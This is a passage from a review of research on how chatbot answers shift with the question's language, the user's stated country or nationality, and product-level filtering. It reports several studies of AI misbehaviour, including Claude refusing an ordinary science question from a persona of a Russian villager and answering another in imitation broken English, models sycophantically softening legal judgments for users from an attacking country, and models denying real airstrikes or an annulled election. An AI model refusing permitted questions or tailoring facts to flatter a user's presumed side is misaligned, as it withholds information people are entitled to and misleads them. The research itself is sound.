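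### Facts that changed or went missing

An airstrike's death toll is a fixed fact, even if nobody knows it exactly. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflicts. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people it had killed. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

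The death tolls GPT-3.5 gave were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 11 or 12 percentage points. These averages leave out evasive answers, which denied that the strike had happened or described some other event. GPT-3.5 gave 50 evasive answers in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, but only seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Kurdish deaths in a Turkish airstrike, it often described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, apparently a garbled account of 13 Turkish captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK killed in 2021.

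When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also searched Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes, which broadly matched the conflict database. GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high in both languages, so the lower Hebrew figures may often have been closer to the truth than the Arabic ones. However, a model that denies a real airstrike makes a worse mistake than one that gets the death toll wrong.

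GPT-3.5 is now old, and it answered from memory, so a current assistant with web search may not make errors of this size. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict.

More recent evidence concerns facts that models leave out. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. Russians, for example, often credit the radio to Alexander Popov, and Italians to Guglielmo Marconi. The study collected 75,896 usable responses. People can disagree about what counts as inventing the radio, but the historical evidence is the same for users in Moscow and Rome.

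The table shows how often the responses mentioned some of the claimants.

| Claimant | Associated language | Mentioned in that language | Mentioned in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

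A response that says "Marconi, although Russians credit Popov" counts as mentioning Popov but doesn't give him the credit. Only 4.6% of responses gave one name as settled fact and left out every rival, so most users would learn that other people had a claim. This share rose to 11.2% when the question named no candidates, as in "Who invented the radio?", which is how most people would ask it. For insulin, the share was 23.6% across all question types. The usual story credits the Canadian Frederick Banting and leaves out the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

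The results are fairly robust. Responses in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others, so length doesn't explain why they mentioned more people. The researchers also used MRI scanning as a control, because its main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no language effect there. People who ask only in English may lose most from this pattern, because they are less likely to hear about rival inventors, while speakers of Russian or Portuguese hear about both their own inventor and the famous English-speaking one.

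A clearer contradiction appeared in September 2026 in Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, which audits chatbots' answers about elections and wars in several languages. The project asked Qwen3.7 Plus why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election had been annulled. In Russian, the model confirmed the annulment. In English and Romanian, it denied in two of three test rounds that the annulment had happened. According to the international observers' final report, ODIHR's *Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), the Constitutional Court did annul the election after finding coordinated manipulation on social networks.

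The languages that got wrong answers included Romanian, the language of the voters concerned. But three rounds are too few to show that language was the cause. If the Russian answers were all correct, four of the nine answers were denials. Four denials spread at random across nine answers would leave one of the three languages with none more than a third of the time. The model also confirmed the annulment in English in all three rounds when Policy Genome worded the question differently, so it was not simply ignorant of the fact in English. Web search, which the test did not use, might have prevented the error.

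Policy Genome also found a more consistent omission. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search on, about Russian interference in French presidential elections. The answers in English, Russian and German mentioned recent attacks on likely candidates for 2027. All three French answers left out these attacks, although French voters have the most use for the information. The French answers described earlier Russian interference, and the question didn't name an election year, so the model may just have interpreted the question more narrowly in French.

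The language of the question also affected what web search returned. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones. The models may not have used those pages.

### Where language made little difference

Changing the language of a question does not always change the answer. Policy Genome asked seven models whether the US president could cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal results. Both questions are politically charged and the subject of false claims, but Policy Genome could not confirm a difference in meaning between languages for any of the models, even without web search. This shows that a sensitive political topic is not enough to make answers diverge. It doesn't prove the answers were correct, since a model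 can repeat the same mistake in every language.

Opinions can also be stable. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) had models agree or disagree with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. The researchers first reworded the prompts to see which of 15 models gave steady answers, and kept only six. Without this step, they could have mistaken random changes for effects of language.

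Across all the statements, the six models showed no significant difference between English and any of the other languages. They did show a few differences on individual topics. For example, they favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The differences between models were much larger than those between languages.

Agreement between languages could have been a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the models, using only English text, to favour left-wing or right-wing statements from party manifestos. The models' positions moved in the same direction in all five languages. This suggests that a model doesn't have separate opinions for each language, at least among languages as closely related as these.

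These findings seem to conflict with Chupilkin's, but the experiments differ. Weeber and colleagues used older and mostly small models, and their five languages all have plenty of training text. They also asked about topics such as taxes and welfare, which people argue about within Germany and within Italy, so there is no obvious German or Italian side for a model to pick up, as there is a Ukrainian and a Russian side to the war in Ukraine. It is reasonable to guess that language matters most when its speakers are a party to the dispute, or when an event gets much more coverage in one language than in another. Nobody has tested this directly by putting both kinds of question to the same models.

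### What a language swap cannot show

Language is a poor proxy for location, though language swaps are often read as evidence about what people in different countries see. Latvia has one of the most pro-Ukrainian scores in Chupilkin's ranking of countries because the ranking uses Latvian, the country's official language. But many people in Riga speak Russian at home, and the Russian score would better reflect the answers they get. Mexico and Colombia get the same score because both use Spanish, whatever their people or governments think about the war.

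Most of the experiments in this section also used developer interfaces, without the other location signals that a real assistant may have. So they can't show whether an assistant would answer a question in Russian differently for a user in Riga than for one in Moscow.

A language swap also cannot show why an answer changed. The model might infer from the language that the user is in Russia and adapt to the place, or it might sycophantically match the opinions it expects a Russian speaker to hold. Or it might make no guess about the user and reproduce claims that are common in Russian text. These possibilities call for different remedies, and separating them requires experiments that keep the language fixed and change the user's stated country or nationality. In the invention study, the models also replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the effect could come from reading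 Russian or from writing it. Guey and colleagues suggest varying the language of the question while keeping the language of the answer fixed.

Translation can also change the question. Alali and colleagues asked in English which side "is justified" in the war that began in 2022, and used machine translation for the other languages. The Ukrainian version in their paper keeps this meaning, but the Russian version misspells "Russia" and roughly means which side "came forward" in the conflict, which drops the idea of justification. The error seems to have been harmless, since all seven models kept the same position on the war in both languages. A similar error in a question about Kashmir or the Aegean could change the answers in a way that looks like political bias. Chupilkin's 112 translations had only automatic checks, which are probably least reliable in languages such as Sango.

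Even a careful translator can have trouble with names. South Korea and Japan both claim a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Using the local name in each language changes the political content of the question, but using "Dokdo" in Japanese produces a question that few Japanese speakers would ask. Questions with numerical answers, such as death tolls, avoid some of these problems because the answers are easy to compare, although the names of places and armed groups still need translating.

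Ordinary political words can have the same effect. Policy Genome asked Grok 4.6 whether the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party in France, is pro-Russian. In all five rounds, the answer began with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French. The difference was more stable than the one over Romania's election, and it persisted with web search on. But the answers in both languages acknowledged the party's ties to Russia. In the French answers, "pro-Russian" meant something like acting for the Kremlin, while in the Ukrainian ones a history of ties and sympathetic positions was enough. If French and Ukrainian speakers use the word differently, both answers could be fair to the question as their readers would understand it.

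## Experiments that keep the language and change the user's stated place

An experimenter can separate the effect of a user's place from the effect of their language by writing every prompt in English and adding a place cue, such as "I'm from Poland" or a profile line with a country. If the answer then changes, the reason can't be a bad translation or the model's poor performance in Polish.

Some prompts include the user's location. In others, the model is instructed to answer as if it were from a particular country, which tests something different. A model that takes China's side when told to be a Chinese patriot is following an instruction that ordinary users rarely give.

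Most of these experiments also measure something other than facts, such as place names, cited websites, legal arguments or political opinions. There is very little direct evidence that the user's stated place alone changes the answer to a question whose correct answer is the same everywhere, and the closest study dates from 2024.

### Place names where nobody asked for them

Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured location leakage, the effect that put a "Half Moon Bay" sign in Simon Willison's dog picture. They combined each of 100 open-ended requests unrelated to place, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", with each of 193 countries, producing 19,300 responses for each model and each way of supplying the country. They did the same with 52 creative-writing prompts.

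They supplied the country in three ways: in a short profile at the top of the user's message, in a system prompt saying that the model was assisting a user in that country, and in both together. A control run left the location out.

The leakage rate is the share of responses that mention the supplied country:

Leakage rate = 100 × (responses that mention the supplied country) ÷ (all responses)

A response counts as a leak only if it mentions the country supplied in the profile. If the profile lists Turkey, a mention of Monaco is not a leak. Qwen3-8B did leak when it was given a profile that listed Kiribati and began its metaphor with "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

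The table gives the rates for the 100 open-ended requests.

| Model | Profile in the user's message | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Without a location, no model's rate exceeded 0.04%, so the effect is real for all five. Its size depends heavily on where the country appears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked four times as often from the user's message as from the system prompt, perhaps because it treated the profile as something the user wanted it to use. GPT-5-nano leaked more often from the system prompt. The system prompt that Col and Chan print also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", and mentioning Kiribati is an easy way to make a metaphor less generic. A differently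 worded system prompt might lead to less leakage.

Col and Chan describe Llama's highest rate as 793 times its baseline. That baseline is only eight responses out of 19,300, so a few more or fewer would change the multiple greatly, and the percentages are a better guide. One percentage is also in doubt, because the detailed results for Llama list 1,714 leaks among 19,300 responses for the profile method, which is 8.9%, but give the rate as 22.3%. The printed rate would be right if that run had only about 7,700 responses. If the count and sample size are right, the profile method produced leaks less than half as often as the system prompt.

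The counting method is also crude. A program searched the first 500 characters of each response for the country's name, or for any word in that name longer than three letters. For an Australian user, it would miss a film plot set in Sydney that didn't mention "Australia", even though one of the paper's examples of leakage is a car chase through Sydney. It would also wrongly count a fairy tale about a kingdom for a user in the United Kingdom. The near-zero baseline suggests that false matches were rare, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

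Another control kept the profile but gave the location as "Unknown". Llama's rate was 0.5% (12 times the baseline) with the profile in the user's message, 2.2% (56 times) with the system prompt and 2.9% (72 times) with both. Some responses treated "Unknown" as a country, including one set "in the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan conclude that the format of a user profile influences the response even when it contains no location.

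The examples support this, but the multiples don't measure it well, because the program looked for the word "unknown" in this condition and for country names in the baseline. A detective story or a poem may well contain "unknown" without any prompting, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened when there was no profile. An operator can avoid the problem by deleting the whole line when a user has switched location off.

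Col and Chan also tried to train the leakage out of Llama and Qwen by pairing every country with the same neutral response. Leakage barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.6% in Llama and from 12.8% to 12.9% in Qwen. They infer that it is set during the first stage of training. One unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence for that, and they don't report trying the simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore the location when it is irrelevant.

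The experiment shows that models use a location line even when the request gives them no reason to. A model would have to use the line to adjust its facts to it, but none of these results involves a changed fact. Most of the requests had no correct answer, and a metaphor about the tide in Kiribati isn't false.

### Different sources for the same question

Location can also affect an answer by changing which web pages the assistant finds. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 300 English questions that named no place. A third asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a third had answers that depend on place ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and a third were not local ("best robot vacuum").

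They sent the questions to ChatGPT's search tool with the location field set to one of 19 cities, 15 of them in the United States. In a second experiment, they left the field empty and sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through internet connections in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They made every request twice, because an assistant often cites different pages when it gets the identical question again. The effect of location is whatever difference remains after subtracting this repeat-run disagreement:

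Location effect = (overlap between identical requests) − (overlap between requests from different places)

The overlap is the number of websites that both answers cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. An effect of 0 means that changing the location made no more difference than asking again.

| Type of question | ChatGPT, two US cities in the location field | ChatGPT, two countries in the location field | Gemini, connections in two countries |
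|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Place-dependent | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Not local | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The two assistants used different location signals. ChatGPT's answers depended on the location field and not on the connection. Gemini's answers depended on the country of the connection and not on coordinates that the researchers supplied, and they did not differ between New York and Los Angeles. These results come from developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may differ, since ChatGPT may use the IP address in its app.

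ChatGPT's sources changed with the city for local questions and hardly changed for the rest, which is close to what a user would want. The model wrote the place into its search queries, and the search system also adjusted its results when the queries named no place. When a user in Boise, Idaho, asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT cited Oregon State University's gardening service.

Gemini's result for non-local questions is more worrying. People in London and Sydney who ask it the same non-local question get answers based on noticeably different websites. Different websites can give the same facts, and Chen and Koudas did not check whether the facts differed. They did compare the businesses, brands and products the answers recommended, and Gemini's recommendations for these questions also changed slightly with the country.

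Both tests used small models. When the researchers repeated part of the ChatGPT test with the full-size GPT-5.4, the effect on non-local questions was 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the small model on the same questions. The comparison covers only 20 questions, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models are better at ignoring an irrelevant location.

When the location field was empty, ChatGPT asked for a ZIP code or city in response to 63% of the nearby questions. Models evidently ask when a question says "near me", though they seldom do for other ambiguous questions. When ChatGPT searched without asking, its sources overlapped much more with those for US cities (0.25) than with those for other countries (0.10). This fits the report on OpenAI's developer forum that models with the search tool assume the user is in the United States.

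### Users from one side of a conflict

Sycophancy is more likely to be a problem when the question is about the user's own country. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in legal analyses of imaginary wars.

Their main experiment changed the countries in the question, not the user's country. They wrote 61 scenarios of international crimes, set in the future, and presented each one twice, swapping the attacker and the victim. In one version of a scenario, Armenia's armed forces abduct and recruit about 3,500 children from Azerbaijani communities. In the other, Azerbaijan's forces do the same to Armenian children. The models had to classify the crime, rate its severity, or argue for one side. Mistral-Small-3.2 raised the possibility of genocide only when Azerbaijan was the attacker.

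Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each pair of responses from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less equally than they treated fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. Swapping the countries also changed the responses more than rewording the opening sentence did.

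For the nationality test, Abboud and colleagues kept the scenario fixed and began the prompt with one of three sentences. The user was "a law student", a law student from the attacking country, or a law student from the victim country. The judge did not see this sentence, so it couldn't tell which response was meant for whom. It decided which of two responses was kinder to the attacker, and the researchers combined its decisions into an index:

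Index = (share of pairs that shift toward the user's country) − (share that shift away from it)

The main comparison was between responses to a student from the attacking country and responses to a student from the victim country, with 256 pairs per model. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only the highest value, for Qwen3.5-397B, was statistically significant. In that model, 21% of the pairs shifted toward the user's country and 9% shifted away. MiniMax-M2.7 shifted more often in both directions, with 33% toward and 23% away. A Russian student who asks about a Russian attack may therefore get a response that is gentler on Russia than the one a Ukrainian student gets, but sometimes it will be harsher.

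Two further comparisons used the student with no stated nationality as a baseline. The softening index measures whether a model is milder toward the attacker when the user comes from the attacking country. Both Qwen models were, with indices of 0.16 and 0.18. The hardening index measures whether a model is harsher toward the attacker when the user comes from the victim country, and no model was significantly so. This index was slightly negative for both Qwen models, which weakly suggests that mentioning either nationality made them a little milder. The experiment did not include a student from an uninvolved country, such as Chile, which would have helped to test this.

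Most pairs of responses differed without favouring either country. The average difference was 2 to 4 points on the 15-point scale, and giving the neutral student a nationality changed the responses by about as much. Part of this difference probably comes from changing the prompt at all. The models were set to always pick the most probable next word, and at that setting one extra phrase near the start can change the rest of the text.

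A stated nationality changes models' legal analysis, but on this evidence it rarely makes them consistently favor the user's country. The test covered only English and seven open models. It also supplied the facts of each scenario, so it could show changes in how the models judged an attack but not in whether they said a real attack had happened.

### Telling the model where it comes from

The shifts are much larger when researchers give the nationality to the model. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 historical events on which two of four powers (the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union) disagree. For each event, a model read a neutral description and both national accounts. It then chose one as correct, or said that both were equally correct or both wrong.

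On disputes between the United States and China, the four models chose China's account in 14% to 24% of cases. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account in 81% of cases. When the researchers added the instruction "You are a Chinese patriot" and told the models to answer from the Chinese perspective, the models chose China's account in 93% to 100% of cases.

The instruction also affected disputes in which China was not one of the two sides. Without it, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account of events that divided the United States and the Soviet Union 76% of the time and the Soviet account 16%. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the American account 40% of the time and the Soviet one 48%, apparently inferring which side a Chinese patriot would support.

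This shows that these models easily adopt a national viewpoint when asked, but not that they would do so for a user who merely lives in Shanghai. But an operator could produce the same effect with one line in the system prompt.

Salnikov and colleagues also translated the prompts into Russian, French and Chinese, and describe the effect of language as marginal. But their figures for the 14 disputes between the United States and China show larger shifts in some models. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account in 11 disputes when prompted in English and eight when prompted in Chinese, and GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, fell from ten to seven. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, rose from four to seven, and Llama 4 Maverick from four to six. Chinese prompts therefore did not consistently move models toward China's view, and with only 14 disputes, some of these shifts may be chance.

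Another experiment found that language mattered more than nationality. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, gave 15 models a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They varied the language of the questions and the nationality they assigned to the model, using the 50 most populous countries and their official languages. In a later review of this work, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) report that changing the language scattered a model's results about two and a half times as far from their centre as changing its nationality did.

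The ratio may be too high because Helwe and colleagues used machine translation, which could have altered the questions when the language changed but not when only the nationality did. Levy Yeyati and colleagues examined this problem with five models in English, Spanish and French. Differences between the languages persisted with independent translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording. Their main test assigned no nationalities, so it can't show what the ratio would be with better translations.

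The two studies that compare language with nationality reach opposite results, and a likely reason is that their instructions differ in strength. "You are a Chinese patriot" specifies which side the model should take, while a bare nationality leaves the model to decide what, for example, a Brazilian thinks about taxes, a subject on which Brazilians hold different views. There is probably no general answer to whether language or nationality matters more.

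Changing the language and changing the stated place can also shift answers in the same direction. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to surveys of moral and social values with those of American and Chinese participants. The models resembled the Americans more, but the gap narrowed when the questions were in Chinese or the models were told that they came from China.

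Even a test that uses factual questions can have this problem. One prompt in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tells the model to adopt the perspective of a typical resident of a country and to rely on what such a person "would consider natural, correct, and factual". The questions that follow are about which language a given person speaks. If a model answered differently as a typical Bulgarian than as a typical Swede, it might be reporting a belief common in that country, as instructed.

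### Science questions from different users

The closest published test of fixed facts is Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions in English, with 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions on common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. A short biography of the user came before each question, except in a control run. The Claude model was Claude 3 Opus, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, so all three models are long out of date.

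In one experiment, the researchers adapted real biographies of PhD students and varied the country, university and name. In another, they wrote biographies of people with little education from the same three countries. The table shows the share of questions Claude answered correctly, averaged over a male and a female version of each user.

| User | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2% | 95.6% |
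| PhD student, United States | 79.7% | 95.1% |
| PhD student, Iran | 74.1% | 92.1% |
| PhD student, China | 81.6% | 95.5% |
| Little education, United States | 74.6% | 92.0% |
| Little education, Iran | 73.6% | 80.0% |
| Little education, China | 73.2% | 83.8% |

Among the PhD students, only the Iranians got clearly worse answers from Claude than a user with no biography, and the Chinese students got better answers than that user on TruthfulQA. So being foreign alone did not lower accuracy. On the science questions, country mattered much more for users with little education, with a 12 percentage point gap in accuracy between the American and the Iranian.

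The other two models showed no comparable pattern. GPT-4's accuracy on SciQ fell by two or three points for users with little education, but the drop was nearly the same for all three countries. Llama 3 got about 75% right for these users, wherever they came from, compared with 89% without a biography.

Part of Claude's decline came from refusals, which count as failures to answer correctly. Across several of the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.0% from American users with little education. One biography described Alexei, who comes from a small village in Russia and likes fishing and old cars. Claude declined to tell him which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, and suggested that they talk about fishing or folk music. Without a biography, it gave the correct answer, nuclear bombs. Claude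 answered another of Alexei's questions correctly, with "bar graph", but in imitation broken English.

A refusal withholds a fact but doesn't replace it with a false one. Even so, two people who asked the same exam question got different information because of who they seemed to be.

The study can't isolate the effect of place, because the biographies changed several things at once. An Iranian PhD student had a Persian name and a degree from Tehran. Alexei's biography was in broken English, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures. They also ran a more closely matched test that compared educated and less educated users from the United States and Iran. Claude's accuracy on SciQ was 94.1% for the educated American and 94.8% for the educated Iranian, so the country made almost no difference. For the less educated users, it was 91.7% for the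 American and 69.3% for the Iranian, a gap that the mention of Iran alone can't explain.

No published experiment seems to have run the simplest test on current models. That test would ask a fixed-fact question, such as whether a court annulled Romania's 2024 election, add only the user's country, and check whether the facts in the answer change more than they do when the identical prompt is run again. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that existing tests of local knowledge supply one country at a time, so they can't show whether an answer changes with the country. Their own paired test can show this, but only for questions whose correct answer depends on place. In a paired test of fixed facts, a model would pass by giving the same correct answer both times.

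## Audits of deployed products from different countries

Most of the experiments so far tested models through a developer interface, or API. Ordinary users instead use an app or website, where the company adds other software around the model. An audit tests that product from outside, ideally under the same conditions as ordinary users in each country.

No published audit seems to have asked a chatbot the same contested questions, in the same language, through network addresses in several countries, and compared the facts in its answers. Similar designs exist for other subjects. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) collected Google's results for 120 English health queries for each of 11 countries, and repeated the queries during May 2026. Audits of chatbots have measured refusals, mentions of political parties or accuracy on news, but most changed the language along with the country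 or never changed the location.

### What a product adds to the model

A company can treat users differently by country without changing the model. It can block a whole country, put the user's location into the system prompt, or run a web search that ranks pages differently in each country. It can also filter questions before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user.

Country blocks are the easiest to observe. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, tested whether eight commercial models could be reached from 12 countries. OpenAI's models were unavailable from China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, while DeepSeek's were available from all 12 countries.

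Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above some search results, depend on less visible rules. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on 13.7% of searches, and much less often on politically sensitive ones. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found them less often from a German location than from a US one, so someone in Germany may get a list of links where someone in the US gets a written answer. Differences within a country may be smaller. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared results for 528 baby care and pregnancy queries sent from five US cities, and found no significant difference in how often overviews appeared or, in a sample of 100 queries, in what they contained.

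Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much the software around a model affects its test scores. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine standard tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the apps' web pages and the matching APIs. They used fresh browsers, turned off memory, and turned off web search where they could. The APIs still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the web pages, and their results were slightly more consistent from run to run. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

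The researchers then tried to make the APIs behave like the apps by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the randomness and reasoning settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. Companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model an app uses, so part of the gap could come from mismatched versions. All the requests came from one network, so the study did not test the effect of location. But its results are a reason to be careful with claims about what users in a country see when those claims are based only on API tests. As *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, companies also update products and models without announcing it, so the results may not last.

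### Moderation from 12 countries

To study users in different locations, Lipphardt and colleagues varied the network location as well as the language. They collected 1,118 sensitive questions and statements on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and dangerous topics such as bomb-making, and translated them into 13 languages. They used VPNs to send a selection to eight commercial models from each country where the models were available. They also ran eight models on their own servers, and collected more than 700,000 responses in total. They accessed all the commercial models through APIs, so the test did not cover the chat apps.

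The study counts a refusal as hard moderation. Soft moderation is a very broad category that includes answers that are evasive, incomplete, false or buried in warnings. For example, when a prompt called gay people a burden on society, Gemini replied that it strongly disagreed and that everyone deserves respect. The researchers' classifier labelled this reply as soft moderation, and the researchers agreed, though many people would call it a direct answer.

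Some figures presented as differences between locations are actually differences between prompt languages. Lipphardt and colleagues report soft moderation in 14.3% of German "contexts" and 24.9% of Zulu ones, but these are averages across all locations for prompts written in German and Zulu.

The country averages are also hard to compare because they don't all cover the same models. Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%, but only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok were available there. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated more than any other model in the study (38.4%), while GPT-4.1, which moderated the least (20.6%), was missing from the Russian average. Russia could therefore have had the highest rate even if every model treated Russian addresses like all the others.

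Comparing the same model's responses across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its responses to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. This is the study's best evidence that a network address can matter, though it is still weak. The researchers picked out this case because it varied so much, and they did not repeat their queries, so they could not separate the effect of location from ordinary variation between runs. Google may also have updated the model, a preview version, during the roughly three months of data collection. The researchers also used more than one VPN service, and *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that the choice of service can change what researchers measure from a country.

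Lipphardt and colleagues also had two other models check the responses for factual errors. Both checkers found errors in 6.4% of the responses from DeepSeek's API and 1.9% of those from GPT-4.1. The paper reports these rates by model, not by the location of the request. The responses are public, so someone could still compare the rates by location.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, so the researchers compared the company's service with the model run locally. The paper's abstract and conclusion state that DeepSeek softened or withheld more when run locally, but the detailed results show the opposite for soft moderation, with 26.8% through the company's API and 23.2% locally. Outright refusals were slightly more common locally, at 4% compared with 3.5%. For statements about religion in China, the total moderation rate was 41% through the API and about 24% locally. The detailed figures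 are probably right, since several parts of the paper show the same direction and the abstract gives only a relative difference. If so, DeepSeek's service may add a filter, and people who use it may learn less about some Chinese topics than people who run the model themselves.

### Chatbots before two elections

An audit can imitate a real user more closely by controlling a browser. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) did this before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. Its bots were automated Firefox browsers that typed at human speed and scrolled through the results. Each connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a home internet connection in the chosen place, and used a browser language suited to the audit.

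For the European election, the researchers placed five bots each in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. The bots searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo with neutral queries such as "european parliament parties", first in English in every country and then in the local language. This produced 1,455 pages of results. Another 2,903 pages came from 15 US counties.

The researchers counted which parties and politicians appeared in the headlines and web addresses. In the European results, the radical right's share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of news coverage. The radical right also dominated the mentions in most countries, except in Google's results in Germany and Austria. In the United States, the two parties' shares of mentions did not differ noticeably between Democratic and Republican areas. The study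 did not separate friendly headlines from hostile ones, so a high share of mentions does not necessarily mean favorable coverage.

The evidence on chatbots is much thinner. The European part asked four questions, such as "Who should I vote for in European elections 2024?", only in each country's main language. The researchers collected about 45% of the answers by hand from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, through a single residential address per country. They collected the rest through OpenAI's API a year after the election. According to the caption of the paper's overview figure, the prompt language stood in for the user's location. With one address per country, the researchers could not tell whether a second user in Poland would have got the same answers as the first.

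Refusals differed by country in the answers collected by hand:

| Country | ChatGPT refused | Copilot refused |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 50% | 25% |
| Germany | 50% | 25% |
| Ireland | 17% | 50% |
| Poland | 50% | 25% |
| Portugal | 50% | 25% |

Only Ireland stands out, in opposite directions for the two products. It was also the only country where the questions were in English, so the language could be the reason. Austria and Germany are the only pair with different addresses but the same language. Their rates are identical, but so are those of Poland and Portugal, where the languages differ. With so few questions, a single refusal can move a country's rate by 25 percentage points.

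The figures may not be reliable either. Elsewhere, Damião and colleagues report an overall ChatGPT refusal rate of 10% for the same answers, which can't be right if the lowest rate in any country was 17%. They also report no refusals through the API. The difference might come from a filter in the app, but OpenAI could equally have changed the model or relaxed its election rules during the year between the two tests.

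### Search engines as a comparison

Researchers have audited search engines for longer than they have audited chatbots, and search audits have better ways to deal with random variation. Researchers usually run identical bots that search from the same place at the same time, and measure how much their results differ.

Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, used this method to study searches about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Their simplest bots differed only in network location, which was Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. A second type also had the local browser language, and a third had a browsing history as well. The bots of the first two types sent 27 queries about the conflict and 27 general ones, such as "how to tie a tie", to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. To compare two lists of results, the researchers used a measure that gives the most weight to the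 top of the page:

D = 1 − 0.3 × Σ 0.7^(d−1) × (pages that both lists have in their first d results ÷ d)

The sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Identical lists score 0, and lists with nothing in common score 1.

Search results tended to differ more between bots in different countries than between identical bots in the same country, even when only the network location changed. The effect of location was stronger for queries about the conflict and clearest on DuckDuckGo. Setting the browser to the local language increased the differences, especially on Google.

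This does not prove that search engines treat the conflict differently from other news. The conflict queries mostly returned news sites, while the general ones returned lifestyle and health pages. If search engines favour national news outlets, any query about current events could show the same pattern, and the study did not test queries about other news.

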